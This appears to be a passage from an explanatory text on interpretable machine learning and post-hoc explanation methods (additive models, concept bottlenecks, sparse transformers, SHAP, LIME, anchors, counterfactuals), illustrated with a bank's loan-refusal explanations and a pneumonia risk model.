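| Audience | Adults whose personal loan application the model has refused, and who have no training in finance or computing |
| Moment | The explanation appears on the same screen as the refusal and stays in the applicant's online account for a year |
| Content | It names up to three changes to the application that, made together, would have led the model to approve it, or states that no change within the applicant's control would have done so |
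| Form | It has at most 120 words and no charts, and ends with the phone number of someone who can correct wrong data |
| Reading level | Eighth grade or lower on the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which uses the length of sentences and the number of syllables per word |
| Pass criterion | In 200 test refusals where the explanation names changes, making those changes produces an approval every time. At least 24 of 30 people from the audience can say in their own words why the bank refused the loan and what would have changed the decision |

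To follow the singularity rule, the team would number each part separately in the final document, so that a failure on reading level wouldn't hide a success on content.

The content has the greatest effect on the design. Applicants can act on "pay off £2,000 of your card debt", but not on a change to a score that another company calculated by a secret method. If the model depends heavily on inputs like that, the team has to replace them or accept that many applicants will be told only that no change they could have made would have helped. The team needs to find this out while it is still comparing models. The requirement also has a loophole, because the first test would never apply to a system that gave everyone that message. The bank should limit how often the message may appear, and check a sample of these cases by searching for changes that would have worked.

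The first test also checks whether the explanation is true. In the earlier example, a bank's model refused an applicant because of her postcode, but the bank could have blamed her low income. That explanation would fail the test, because the model would still refuse her when testers raised the income in her application and ran it again. The bank can run this test only if it can submit altered applications to the model, which it should confirm with any outside supplier before signing a contract. The phrase "would have led the model to approve it" describes a past decision, but an applicant could easily read it as a promise about the next one. Either the text must rule out that reading or the bank must be willing to honour the promise.

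To show the explanation on the refusal screen, the system has to find the changes within seconds or delay the decision until it has them. Some explanation methods may be too slow. Keeping the text for a year takes little storage, but staff who answer the phone will also need the data and model version behind it, so the bank has to store those too.

The reading level affects the choice of inputs. Before the team approves an input called "revolving utilisation", someone has to give it a plain name, such as "how much of your credit card limit you use". An input that nobody can describe to a 13-year-old is a candidate for removal. The team must also decide whether to assemble the text from sentences written and checked by a person or have a language model write it. The bank can check most of the wording of fixed sentences before launch, but it would have to check every explanation from a language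 model as the system produced it.

A readability formula doesn't measure whether a text makes sense, so the pass criterion also involves people. The bank will have to recruit and pay 30 people who have never worked on the system. If exactly 24 succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate among such applicants runs from about 61% to 92%. That may be enough to catch a bad explanation before launch, but the bank would need a larger sample or a higher pass mark to promise that four in five applicants will understand.

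Somebody must also have the authority to delay the launch if the system fails. Specifying an exact reading level did not make the students in the eye-screening experiment write more plainly, and it may not help a bank's developers either unless there are consequences for missing that level.

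## Models built so that people can read their reasoning

The bank's requirement for refused applicants is much easier to meet with an inherently interpretable model, because developers can see how it combines its inputs. The simplest readable designs suit data in tables, such as loan applications and medical records. Images and text need more elaborate designs, because a single pixel or token means little by itself.

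### Rule lists and small trees

A rule list is a series of if-then statements that the computer checks in order, applying the first one that fits. A lending model might refuse anyone who missed two payments in the past year, then anyone whose debts exceed half their income, and approve everyone else. People can read such a list as they would the hand-written rules of a program like MYCIN, but a training algorithm chose the list's conditions, thresholds and order from past data.

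In a decision tree, each answer leads to another question until the path ends at a decision or a probability, and that path is the explanation. A tree of yes-or-no questions that is three questions deep has at most eight endings and fits on a page. One that is ten deep can have 1,024, and few people would read it all.

Thresholds make these models easy to read but crude. An applicant whose debts are 49% of her income passes and one at 51% fails, although the bank learns almost nothing about either of them from the difference.

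### Additive models

An additive model replaces the thresholds with curves. It gives each input a curve of its own and adds up the results:

g(E[y]) = b + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + ... + fn(xn)

The inputs are x1 to xn, such as a patient's age and temperature. Each f is a curve that turns one input into a score, and b is a baseline. E[y] is the expected outcome, which for a yes-or-no question is the probability of "yes". The function g converts that probability to a scale on which the scores can be added, usually the log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Logistic regression, an older method, is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

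Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, used this design to predict which pneumonia patients would die. About one patient in ten died, giving a baseline of roughly −2.2 in log-odds. On their curves, being 86 years old adds 0.35 and a temperature above 41.5°C adds at least 1. For an 86-year-old with such a fever, the total would be −0.85 if the fever added exactly 1 and every other score were zero. The formula 1 / (1 + e^0.85) converts this to a probability of about 30%.

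Each curve shows a patient's value along the bottom and that value's effect on risk as the height. Heights above zero mean higher risk, and heights below zero mean lower risk. The age curve is flat at about −0.27 until 50, reaches zero at around 70 and then climbs quickly. Caruana and colleagues suggest that a small jump at 67 might come from changes in people's activity or health insurance when they retire, but they don't know. They doubt that an apparent fall in risk after 100 is real, because the data include very few people that old.

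To interpret a curve correctly, readers also need to know how the data were recorded. The heart-rate curve has an odd shape because 91% of patients have a recorded heart rate of 0. Apparently staff entered 0 for anyone whose pulse they considered normal or hadn't measured. No patient has a recorded rate between 40 and 120, so the curve is meaningless over that range.

Some inputs matter in combination. Cancer, for example, raised the risk most among the youngest patients. Caruana and colleagues therefore added a few terms that each depend on two inputs, and displayed these terms as coloured maps. The final pneumonia model had 46 curves, each for a single input, and 10 maps.

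### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a large research project compared ways of predicting deaths from pneumonia, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

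Another method in the project learned readable rules, one of which was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used this rule to decide whom to admit might have sent patients with asthma home without that care.

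The neural networks had presumably learned the same thing. The researchers knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but could not tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received extra care and so appeared to be at low risk. The researchers rejected the networks and chose logistic regression, where they could change the weight on asthma by hand.

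About two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained their additive model on records of 14,199 patients from the same project. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, but this time anyone who read the curves could see it. A developer could delete the asthma curve, or redraw it with a doctor's help so that asthma raised the risk. Deleting a curve doesn't shift the model's average prediction, because each curve averages zero across the training data. The model also predicted lower risks for people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, a pattern the original researchers had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause but wanted to investigate before changing anything.

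Redrawing a curve takes medical judgement, because the records contain little evidence of how asthma patients fare without intensive care. Whether the curve needs changing depends on the model's purpose. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) described the unedited model as good for health insurers but in need of repair before it guides treatment. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die given the care they normally receive, and the asthma curve is correct for that purpose.

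### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts from the input, then computes its output from those concepts alone. In the eye-screening tool, the first stage might score a photograph for bleeding, swelling and new blood vessels. The second stage would turn the scores into a grade, often with a simple weighted sum. During training, the developers penalise mistakes in the concepts as well as in the final grade. A clinician could compare each score with the photograph and, if the first stage had missed a bleed, correct the score and recalculate the grade.

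Somebody has to label the training examples with the concepts, which *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) describes as a main limitation of the approach. The bottleneck can also reduce accuracy because, as *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, it may discard useful information that the chosen concepts don't cover. If the designers forget a sign of disease, the second stage can't use it. Some designs add an unlabelled channel for whatever the concepts miss, but people can't read the part of the reasoning that uses it. In every version, how the first stage recognises a bleed is as obscure as in any other neural network.

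### What readability costs on data in tables

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explaining unreadable models is likely to perpetuate bad practices, and that developers should build interpretable ones instead. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) doubts that a high-stakes decision ever requires a black box, and criticizes most people who use machine learning for not trying to build a readable alternative. If that is right, a bank that chooses an unreadable model may be giving up explanations without any benefit.

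Caruana and colleagues' results support this view. They compared five methods on the pneumonia data and on a much larger dataset, used to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of going home. Random forests and boosted trees each combine many decision trees, too many for a person to follow.

| Method | Readable design? | AUC, pneumonia | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
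| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs of inputs | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The additive model with pairs came first on one task and effectively tied for first on the other. Logistic regression did clearly worse on readmission, so a team that tried only the oldest readable method would have concluded that readability reduces accuracy. Replacing exact values such as age with ranges that doctors had drawn up lowered the additive model's AUC on the pneumonia data by about 0.01.

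*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) reviews research showing that models with very different structures often perform equally well on the same data. When many models perform about equally well, it is plausible that at least one of them is readable, which is a general reason to expect only small gaps in performance between readable models and others.

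But two hospital tasks from one research group can't establish a rule for all tabular data, and the unreadable methods in the comparison date from 2015 or earlier. Caruana and colleagues also don't report an additive model's score on the dataset where neural networks beat logistic regression by 0.09. A bank can find out which kind of model predicts better for its own loans by training both and comparing them on cases it has held back. This takes little work compared with the rest of the project, and the team should do it before building anything around either model.

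### Language models with most of their connections removed

Language models are a harder case because they have billions of weights and no input columns with an obvious meaning. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to make the computation simple enough to follow. In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, each unit normally connects to many others. After every training step, the researchers set all but the largest weights to zero, which has the same effect as removing those connections. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, until about one in 1,000 remained in their sparsest models.

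The researchers trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 small tasks, each a choice between two possible continuations. For each task, they removed as many units as they could while the model still performed well, and they called what remained a circuit. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

One task was to close quoted text with the same mark, single or double, that opened it. An early layer contains a unit that responds to any opening quotation mark, and another that is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where it determines which mark the model writes. The whole circuit has 12 units and 9 connections.

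The circuit for closing nested lists provided a stronger test because the researchers could use their explanation of it to predict a failure nobody had seen, which is much more convincing than fitting known cases. The model seemed to measure how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, which is what happened. Ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way.

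Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. They also struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and both problems remain, according to the November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Interpreting each circuit by hand took Gao and colleagues about a day's work.

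Most of the remaining weights have no simple description yet. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed single weights from four models and recorded where the predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when each weight mattered, and the researchers tested the rule on new text. The rules held up for 15% and 9.6% of the sampled nonzero weights in two sparse models, and for 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary ones. The fairest comparison is 9.6% against 1.5%, because those two models share an architecture and training text. Sparsity helped, but even in the best model about 85% of the sampled weights failed the test. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it does.

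### Language models built around concepts

Concept bottlenecks reduce performance far less, partly because they make only the last step of the computation readable. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) describes versions that classify and generate text. The classifiers matched or sometimes beat ordinary ones. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* describes models that write protein sequences. These models have up to 3 billion parameters, use more than 700 concepts, and predict sequences about as well as standard models.

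Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from the company Guide Labs, applies the idea to general text. Madsen and colleagues first used an automated system to label the training text, more than a trillion tokens, with about 33,000 concepts covering subjects, tones and other features. An ordinary model converts its final list of activations directly into a score for each possible token. Steerling first splits that list into three parts: the named concepts, about 100,000 further concepts that the model learns on its own, and a residual containing everything else. Each token's score is exactly the sum of the three parts' contributions. In the final version, at most 32 named concepts and 128 of the further concepts contribute to any token.

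After the last stage of training, about 89% of the contribution came from concepts and the rest from the residual. The 89% includes discovered concepts, which no person defined in advance, so it is less impressive than it sounds. The named concepts are also imperfect. A language model judge gave them an average of 3.8 out of 5 for how well their names matched the words they promoted. Guide Labs' release post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that deleting the residual from the trained model had little effect on several tests. But training without a residual reduced the model's ability enough that the team kept the residual.

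If the concepts drive the output, strengthening one should change the text. At first this worked unreliably, and about a third of the concepts tested never became active, however much the team strengthened them. Further training the model to respond to strengthened concepts raised its score from 1.02 to 1.15 on a scale from 0 to 2 that combines fluency with the strength of the concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt had already scored 1.16 on the earlier version.

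Madsen and colleagues don't claim that people can understand the whole model. The layers that decide which concepts to activate remain opaque. Most concepts are topics, which limits what they can explain. If the model gave the wrong date for a battle, knowing that a military history concept was active would not explain the error.

It is hard to tell how much this design reduces a model's ability. On seven benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6%, while six open models of similar size averaged about 58%. It beat two of them, Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, but was well behind OLMo 2 7B at 67.3%. The gap widened after the team trained it to follow instructions. On a different set of tests, it averaged 33.6%, compared with 55.4% for Llama 3 8B. The other base models had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, which may explain much of the difference, but the team did not report results for an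 otherwise identical 8-billion-parameter model without concepts.

Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the concept module, using budgets that varied about a thousandfold, and concluded that the module imposes a small penalty that stays fixed as scale increases. This is encouraging, but the smallest models were at an unusual disadvantage because the module made up about 89% of a 10-million-parameter model and only 4% of Steerling. They acknowledge that some of the apparent improvement with size comes from the module's shrinking share of the model.

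*Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a related design and a cleaner comparison with ordinary models. The design replaces named concepts with prototypes, each tied to a cluster of similar passages in the training data. To explain a token, a developer checks which prototypes were active and reads their passages. The models had between 130 million and 1.6 billion parameters, and they either beat matched ordinary models or came within 2.5 percentage points of them on average. Researchers from Guide Labs worked on both papers, so it would be good for other groups to repeat the results.

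Rudin's argument therefore applies only partly to language models. Making a model's final step readable may lower its score by a few points, but building a model whose whole computation people can follow currently takes at least a hundred times as much computing power and works only for small models.

### Where these designs break

A concept score can contain information that its name doesn't describe. Suppose a bank's model predicts "stable employment" as a score between 0 and 1, then uses it to decide on a loan. Two applicants with identical work histories might score 0.81 and 0.84 because they live in different postcodes. The model can use that difference in its loan decision, while the explanation mentions only employment. The label would be incomplete even if the model's arithmetic were correct and changing the score had exactly the predicted effect. Researchers call this concept leakage.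 Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also contains information about gender.

Leakage happens because training rewards the first stage for passing on anything that improves the final answer. One defence is to train the two stages separately and give the second stage the true labels instead of the first stage's scores. Madsen and colleagues did this part of the time early in training, then phased it out so the model would learn to work with its own predictions. Their four measures of interpretability include how accurately the model detects concepts and how far named and discovered concepts overlap, but none directly tests for hidden information inside a named concept. A bank could test for this by checking whether the concept scores predict an applicant's postcode better than the true labels do.

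Additive models divide credit between correlated inputs in a partly arbitrary way. For one patient at high risk of readmission, the four largest scores came from the number of inpatient stays ever, in the past year, in the past six months and in the past three months. Together they added about 1.1 to the total, but a stay last week counts towards all four, so the model could have divided the 1.1 between them differently. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing an input and retraining can change the curves of correlated inputs. Deleting asthma from the pneumonia data before training could therefore be worse than editing its curve afterwards, because the records also include wheezing, which might absorb some of the same misleading pattern where it would be harder to notice.

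A model designed to be readable can also grow too large to read in full. The readmission model has 4,456 terms, and checking them all at a minute each would take about 74 hours. Caruana and colleagues point out that usually fewer than 100 terms matter for a given patient, and that sorting them by size makes an individual prediction manageable. This helps a doctor with one patient, but a developer who needs to find any other rules like the asthma one before the hospital starts using the model would still have to check every term.

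The data scientists in the study by Kaur, Nori and colleagues showed that even a short model needs the right readers. The asthma rule stood out because the people reading it knew that asthma is dangerous. A bank should have experienced loan officers go through the curves with the developers, since the officers are more likely to notice patterns that reflect how the bank has treated customers in the past.

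## Explaining a single decision by its inputs

A bank that has bought a model it cannot interpret, or built its systems around one, has to explain refusals without relying on the model's internal workings. Four widely used post-hoc methods do this by altering the inputs and recording how the output changes. SHAP and LIME are feature attribution methods, which estimate how much each input contributed to one output. Anchors are rules about the inputs that, when met, nearly always produce the same output, and counterfactual explanations describe a change to the inputs that would have altered the output.

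One refused loan applicant can illustrate all four. She earns £34,000 and owes £9,000 on credit cards. The bank's model, which uses only those two inputs, gives her an approval score of 0.36. The average score is 0.50, and the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 0.55. A real model would have many more inputs, but the steps would be the same.

### SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The inputs are the team, and the amount to divide is the gap between the applicant's score and the average, 0.36 − 0.50 = −0.14. SHAP starts with nothing known about the applicant and reveals her inputs one at a time.

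While an input is unknown, SHAP averages the model's scores over the values that other applicants have. The expected score is 0.50 with neither input known, 0.60 with only her income known, and 0.30 with only her debt known. With both known, it is her actual score, 0.36. How far an input moves the score depends on what is already known, so SHAP averages the input's effect over every order in which the inputs can become known.

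| Order | Change when income becomes known | Change when debt becomes known |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.60 − 0.50 = +0.10 | 0.36 − 0.60 = −0.24 |
| Debt, then income | 0.36 − 0.30 = +0.06 | 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20 |
| Average | +0.08 | −0.22 |

The two averages add up to −0.14, which is the whole gap. For any number of inputs, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

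Here φᵢ is the share of input i, n is the number of inputs, and v(S) is the expected score when only the inputs in the set S are known. The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, including the empty set. |S| is the number of inputs in S, and ! means factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1 and 0! is 1. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs, this fraction is always ½, so income gets ½ × 0.10 + ½ × 0.06 = 0.08.

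Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain an output by adding up shares, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The shares must add up to the output, and an absent input must get no share. If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whichever other inputs are present, its share must not fall. These conditions are reasonable for dividing credit, but they don't cover what would happen if the applicant's income rose.

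Averaging also discards information. Income added 0.10 before the debt was known and 0.06 afterwards, which suggests that a good income counts for less when someone has large debts. A reader who sees only the average of 0.08 cannot tell this.

The number of sets of inputs doubles with every extra input, so 20 inputs form more than a million sets. According to *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022), computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm is fast in every case. SHAP software therefore usually estimates the values from a sample, often using shortcuts that suit a particular kind of model.

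### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes how LIME builds its simpler model around one case. LIME makes thousands of altered copies of the case and runs the original model on each. It weights each copy by its closeness to the original case, then fits a linear model to the results, using only a few inputs so that people can read it. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation.

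For the refused applicant, LIME might report that each extra £1,000 of income raises the score by about 0.015, and each extra £1,000 of card debt lowers it by about 0.05. On that estimate, paying off £4,000 would bring her to 0.56 and get her the loan. But if the true curve flattens out, rerunning the model with the lower debt might give only 0.53. LIME's straight-line estimate is reliable only near the original case, and the explanation doesn't show where that region ends.

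LIME has helped find faults in classifiers. Ribeiro and colleagues trained one to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the messages they had held back from training. LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. Judged only by its accuracy, the classifier would have looked ready to use.

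Ribeiro and colleagues also describe limits of LIME. If the model curves sharply even close to the case, no straight line will describe it well, although the software can measure and report how badly the line fits. The explanation also depends on the units people choose. For an image, LIME hides patches of neighbouring pixels, so it cannot explain a model that labels a photograph "retro" because the whole picture is sepia.

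A method may be too slow to run while an applicant waits. In 2016, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from a model made of 1,000 decision trees, but about ten minutes for each image from a large neural network. Current hardware is faster, but the time still depends on how long the model takes to run and how many altered copies of the input the method needs.

### Anchors

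An anchor is a rule that is enough, or nearly enough, to fix the output whatever the other inputs are. For the refused applicant it might be "card debt above £8,000 and income below £40,000". Two numbers describe how good a rule is. Precision is the proportion of cases satisfying the rule that get the same output as the original, and coverage is the proportion of all cases that satisfy it. In symbols, a rule A is an anchor for the case x if:

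P( f(z) = f(x) | z satisfies A ) ≥ τ

Here f is the model, z is a randomly drawn case and τ is a threshold such as 0.95. A rule so detailed that it fits only one applicant would pass easily but be useless. *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) therefore looked for the shortest rule that passed, adding one condition at a time and estimating precision from samples. Later versions choose the rule with the widest coverage. *MAnchors* (2025) aims to speed up one such version by reusing rules.

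Anchors make it clearer than LIME when an explanation applies. In a simulation on two datasets, about salaries and hospital readmissions, anchors had higher precision than LIME at every level of coverage. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions were favourable, because the models behaved simply over most of the data. They also used anchors to explain a model that answers questions about pictures. For one image, the model answered "banana" to about 95% of questions containing the word "What", which is obviously a fault.

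*Interpretable machine learning for finding intermediate-mass black holes* (2023), which applied anchors in astronomy, notes that rules for cases near the boundary between two outputs can become complicated or cover very few cases. An applicant who just missed a loan may therefore get the least helpful rule. A rule's precision depends on how the software generates its sample. *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules* (2021) points out that anchors use artificial variations on the case instead of the real distribution of the data, and that the search can miss the smallest rule that would be sufficient.

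### Counterfactual explanations

The bank's requirement for refused applicants asked for changes that would have led the model to approve the loan. This is a counterfactual explanation, and Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the standard way to find one:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = the desired output

The original application is x, the altered one is x′, and d measures the distance between them. In practice, the software minimises the distance plus a penalty for missing the desired output, and increases the penalty until the output for the altered application is close enough to the desired one. Starting the search from different random points often produces different altered applications.

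The choice of d affects which change counts as smallest. Suppose the refused applicant would reach 0.56 if she owed £4,000 instead of £9,000, or 0.55 if she earned £46,000 instead of £34,000. In pounds, the change in debt is smaller. But Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much that input typically varies, measured as the median distance from the median. If that is £2,000 for debt and £8,000 for income, the change in debt counts as 2.5 and the change in income as 1.5, so the change in income is smaller.

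It would be better to give her both: "We would have approved this loan if you had owed £4,000 on your cards and had the same income. We would also have approved it if you had earned £46,000 and owed the same amount." She may have savings to pay off £5,000 but no way to earn £12,000 more. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several varied counterfactuals because the closest one may involve something a person can't change.

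They also show that a careless search can produce invalid answers. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, an entrance exam score and an earlier grade-point average, then searched for changes that would give an average prediction. With a plain distance measure, some answers required a grade-point average of 8.4 or −1.6. Others set race to a fraction, although the data recorded it as 0 or 1. Rescaling the distances and allowing only valid values of race fixed both problems.

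After this correction, the counterfactuals for the two Black students in the example included being white, so the network's predictions for them depended on race. But a bank can't show that its model doesn't use race by producing counterfactuals that leave race out, because a counterfactual describes only some of the things an output depends on.

### What each method can answer

| Method | Question it answers | Question it leaves open |
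|---|---|---|
| SHAP | How do the inputs divide up the gap between this score and the average? | Would raising this input raise the score? |
| LIME | Which inputs move the score most in cases very like this one? | How far from this case does that remain true? |
| Anchors | Which facts were almost always enough for this output? | What would have changed it? |
| Counterfactual explanations | What change would have altered the output? | How much did every other input matter? |

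The applicant's results show that an attribution doesn't tell a person how to change a decision. SHAP gave her income a positive share because she earns more than most applicants, yet earning still more is one of the two ways she could get a loan. Someone who looked only for negative shares would have missed it. An attribution also doesn't show which inputs a person can change. In a model with more inputs, her age might have a large share even though she can't change it.

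An attribution is also not a causal claim about the world. In the pneumonia model that learned to treat asthma as a sign of lower risk, SHAP would correctly show asthma reducing the predicted risk, even though asthma does not protect anyone from pneumonia. Counterfactuals have a similar weakness, because they change some inputs and hold the others fixed. An applicant who changed employers to earn £46,000 might be refused again if the model also counted years in the current job, because that number would reset to zero.

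### The choice of baseline

SHAP explains how a model's score for one case differs from a baseline, which somebody has to choose. In a linear model with unrelated inputs, each input's share of that difference is its weight multiplied by its distance from the baseline average. Suppose such a model adds 0.02 to a loan applicant's score for each extra £1,000 of income. If the baseline is all applicants, who earn £30,000 on average, an income of £34,000 gets +0.08. The same income gets −0.12 if the bank uses only approved applicants, who earn £40,000 on average. Both figures are correct, but readers can't tell which comparison a report makes unless it states the baseline.

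Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) found in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the choice of baseline made a practical difference to integrated gradients. This related method adds up the model's rate of change along a path from a baseline to the case. A baseline with every input set to its average generally produced worse results than one with every input set to its minimum. They saw no way to know the right baseline in advance without detailed knowledge of the data and the model. A bank should at least choose one that matches the question. For example, an applicant who asks why she was refused probably wants a comparison with people who got loans.

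### Inputs that move together

SHAP software often fills in unknown inputs as if they were independent of the known ones. Lundberg and Lee present this as an optional assumption that simplifies the calculation. Filling in inputs this way can create impossible applicants, such as a 19-year-old with 20 years of credit history, whose scores then affect the explanation given to a real applicant.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) analyses an extreme case in which two inputs are always equal. It proves that, for a broad family of models, SHAP values then give no information about how the model treats real cases beyond the prediction itself. Two models could agree on every possible applicant and still get different SHAP values, because they differ on impossible applicants whose two inputs are unequal.

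Developers have to choose between a method that includes people who couldn't exist and one that can credit irrelevant inputs. The second method fills in unknown inputs with values that are realistic given the known ones. Bilodeau and colleagues cite earlier work showing that it can give a large share to an input the model never uses, because that input is correlated with one the model does use. A bank might then appear to be using postcodes when it isn't.

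*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. This is because equally good models can use the same inputs differently. If monthly salary and annual income carry the same information, one model may rely mostly on salary and a retrained copy mostly on income. A faithful ranking would then change with retraining, and keeping it fixed would mean misdescribing one of the models or leaving the two inputs unranked. The paper includes a template for disclosing this instability. It would also help if the team grouped near-duplicate inputs under one name, such as "earnings", when selecting inputs.

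### Methods that disagree and models that mislead

Günther and colleagues cite studies in which different methods gave very different explanations of the same decision. Some of this disagreement is harmless, because SHAP compares a case with a baseline while LIME describes how the model behaves near that case. But users rarely know this, and Bilodeau and colleagues mention an example where SHAP and integrated gradients differ and it is unclear which is right. *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (2025) proposes combining the rankings from several methods. That may reduce random variation, but it cannot correct an error that all the methods share, such as treating correlated inputs as independent.

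Disagreement between methods also lets an organisation pick the explanation it prefers. A bank that runs four methods and then shows regulators the explanation it likes best has learned very little from the exercise. It should choose the method and its settings before it sees the results, and record the reasons.

An organisation could even build a model to deceive. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed that models which discriminated entirely by race or gender could receive harmless-looking explanations from both methods. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence, but an auditor would be unwise to rely on explanations alone when the company has a reason to hide something. Wachter and colleagues think large-scale statistical analysis is likely to be better at finding systematic bias than explanations of individual decisions. For a bank, that means comparing approval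 rates and errors across groups of applicants.

### An impossibility result

Bilodeau and colleagues asked whether someone who sees only an attribution can work out how the model would respond to a change. Their theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if the shares it gives the inputs add up to the gap between the output and the baseline. It is linear if, when the model just adds up separate effects, each input's share depends only on its own effect.

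With such a method, any share for an input is compatible with any pattern of behaviour near the case, provided the model can take sufficiently varied shapes, as neural networks can. For example, income might get +0.10 because people on £34,000 score higher than average. Its share would be the same whether the score rose, stayed flat or fell above £34,000, because the share depends on a comparison with a distant baseline, while the applicant wants to know what happens close to her own position.

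The researchers stated the result in terms of a test that uses an attribution to choose between two kinds of behaviour. Its sensitivity is how often it detects one kind, and its specificity is how often it correctly recognises the other, both measured on the model it handles worst. The theorem says:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A test that detects 70% of the models where more income helps can therefore guarantee a correct answer for at most 30% of those where it hurts, which is no better than guessing "helps" at random 70% of the time.

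The researchers also ran experiments, because a worst case may be rare. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval. They tested whether attributions could predict whether slightly raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and two methods based on the model's local rate of change sometimes did much better on tables of data, though not reliably. On images, every method was close to guessing.

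SHAP may still divide the gap correctly, but these results show that people can't safely use the division to predict what a change would do, which is what many of them want. One research group had concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain entry criteria for clinical trials had no effect on survival results. According to Bilodeau and colleagues, a value near zero doesn't justify that conclusion in general.

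Their alternative is to test the model directly by running it on many altered cases. If the model has ten inputs and its output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of cases where a 5% change in the inputs moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. That takes a lot of computation for a large model but is easy for most lending models. The bank's test, which makes the suggested changes and reruns the application, works on the same principle but needs far fewer runs because it checks only specific claims.

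### What would make these explanations more reliable

Günther and colleagues argue that the problem is trying to describe an arbitrarily complicated model from one point, rather than badly designed methods. They call an explanation informative if it lets the reader rule out some way the model might behave on other cases that the prediction alone doesn't rule out. For decision trees of unlimited depth, SHAP values, anchors with less than perfect precision and ordinary counterfactuals all fail this test. Any finite number of them also fails, provided the anchors don't overlap. All three become informative if the reader knows that the tree's depth has a fixed limit.

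Suppose the refused applicant pays her debt down to £3,900, slightly below the £4,000 in her counterfactual. A jagged model could approve her at £4,000 and refuse her at £3,900. It's true that £4,000 would have been enough, but knowing this is nearly useless to her if she can't assume anything about nearby amounts. A guarantee that the bank found the closest possible change would be informative, because she would then know that every smaller change still led to a refusal. But the search methods used in practice don't provide that guarantee.

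A bank can address this before training. It could require that lower debt never reduces the score when everything else stays the same, and confirm that the finished model meets this requirement. Then "£4,000 or less" would be true and more useful. The bank could also limit the model's complexity and report that limit alongside each explanation, as Günther and colleagues recommend. Both options bring the model closer to the readable designs that Rudin prefers, which gives her argument some support.

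The proofs cover only what a reader can conclude with certainty, not whether explanations make some conclusions more probable. Günther and colleagues accept that even uninformative explanations can be useful for exploring data or debugging code, where a wrong lead only wastes time. For example, after LIME picked out the word "Posting", the developers could check their suspicion against the training data, which a refused applicant cannot do.

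### Tokens and retrieved documents

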